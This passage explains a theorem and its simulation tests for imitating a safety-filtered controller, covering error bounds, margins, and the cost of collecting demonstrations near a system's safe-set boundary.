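Here M is the copy's largest error on the demonstrations, r is the largest distance from a state near the boundary to a demonstration, L is how sharply the copy's action can change from one state to the next, and φ sets part of the expert's extra caution. With L = 10, r = 0.02, M = 0.2 and φ = 2, h can fall to −0.04. The guarantee therefore covers a slightly larger set than the original safe set, so engineers have to draw the original far enough inside the real limits that the larger set also fits within them.

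M and r are worst-case values, whereas ordinary cloning reduces an average error. The theorem also assumes that a given state always produces the same image, so it doesn't cover changes in weather or lighting.

Cosner and colleagues tested the method in simulation on an inverted pendulum and on a car driving round a track, with image-based networks of about 3.4 million parameters. They ran the pendulum for one second and the car for three, starting from many points in each system's safe set, and neither system left its set. But for the car they chose margins that were probably much smaller than the theorem requires, because the true constants are hard to estimate and would have made the expert too cautious.

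Collecting the demonstrations would be harder outside a simulator. The pendulum has two state variables, so its boundary is a curve. For a robot with six state variables, the boundary is a five-dimensional surface. Taking ten samples in each direction would require 100,000 demonstrations, each starting close to failure.
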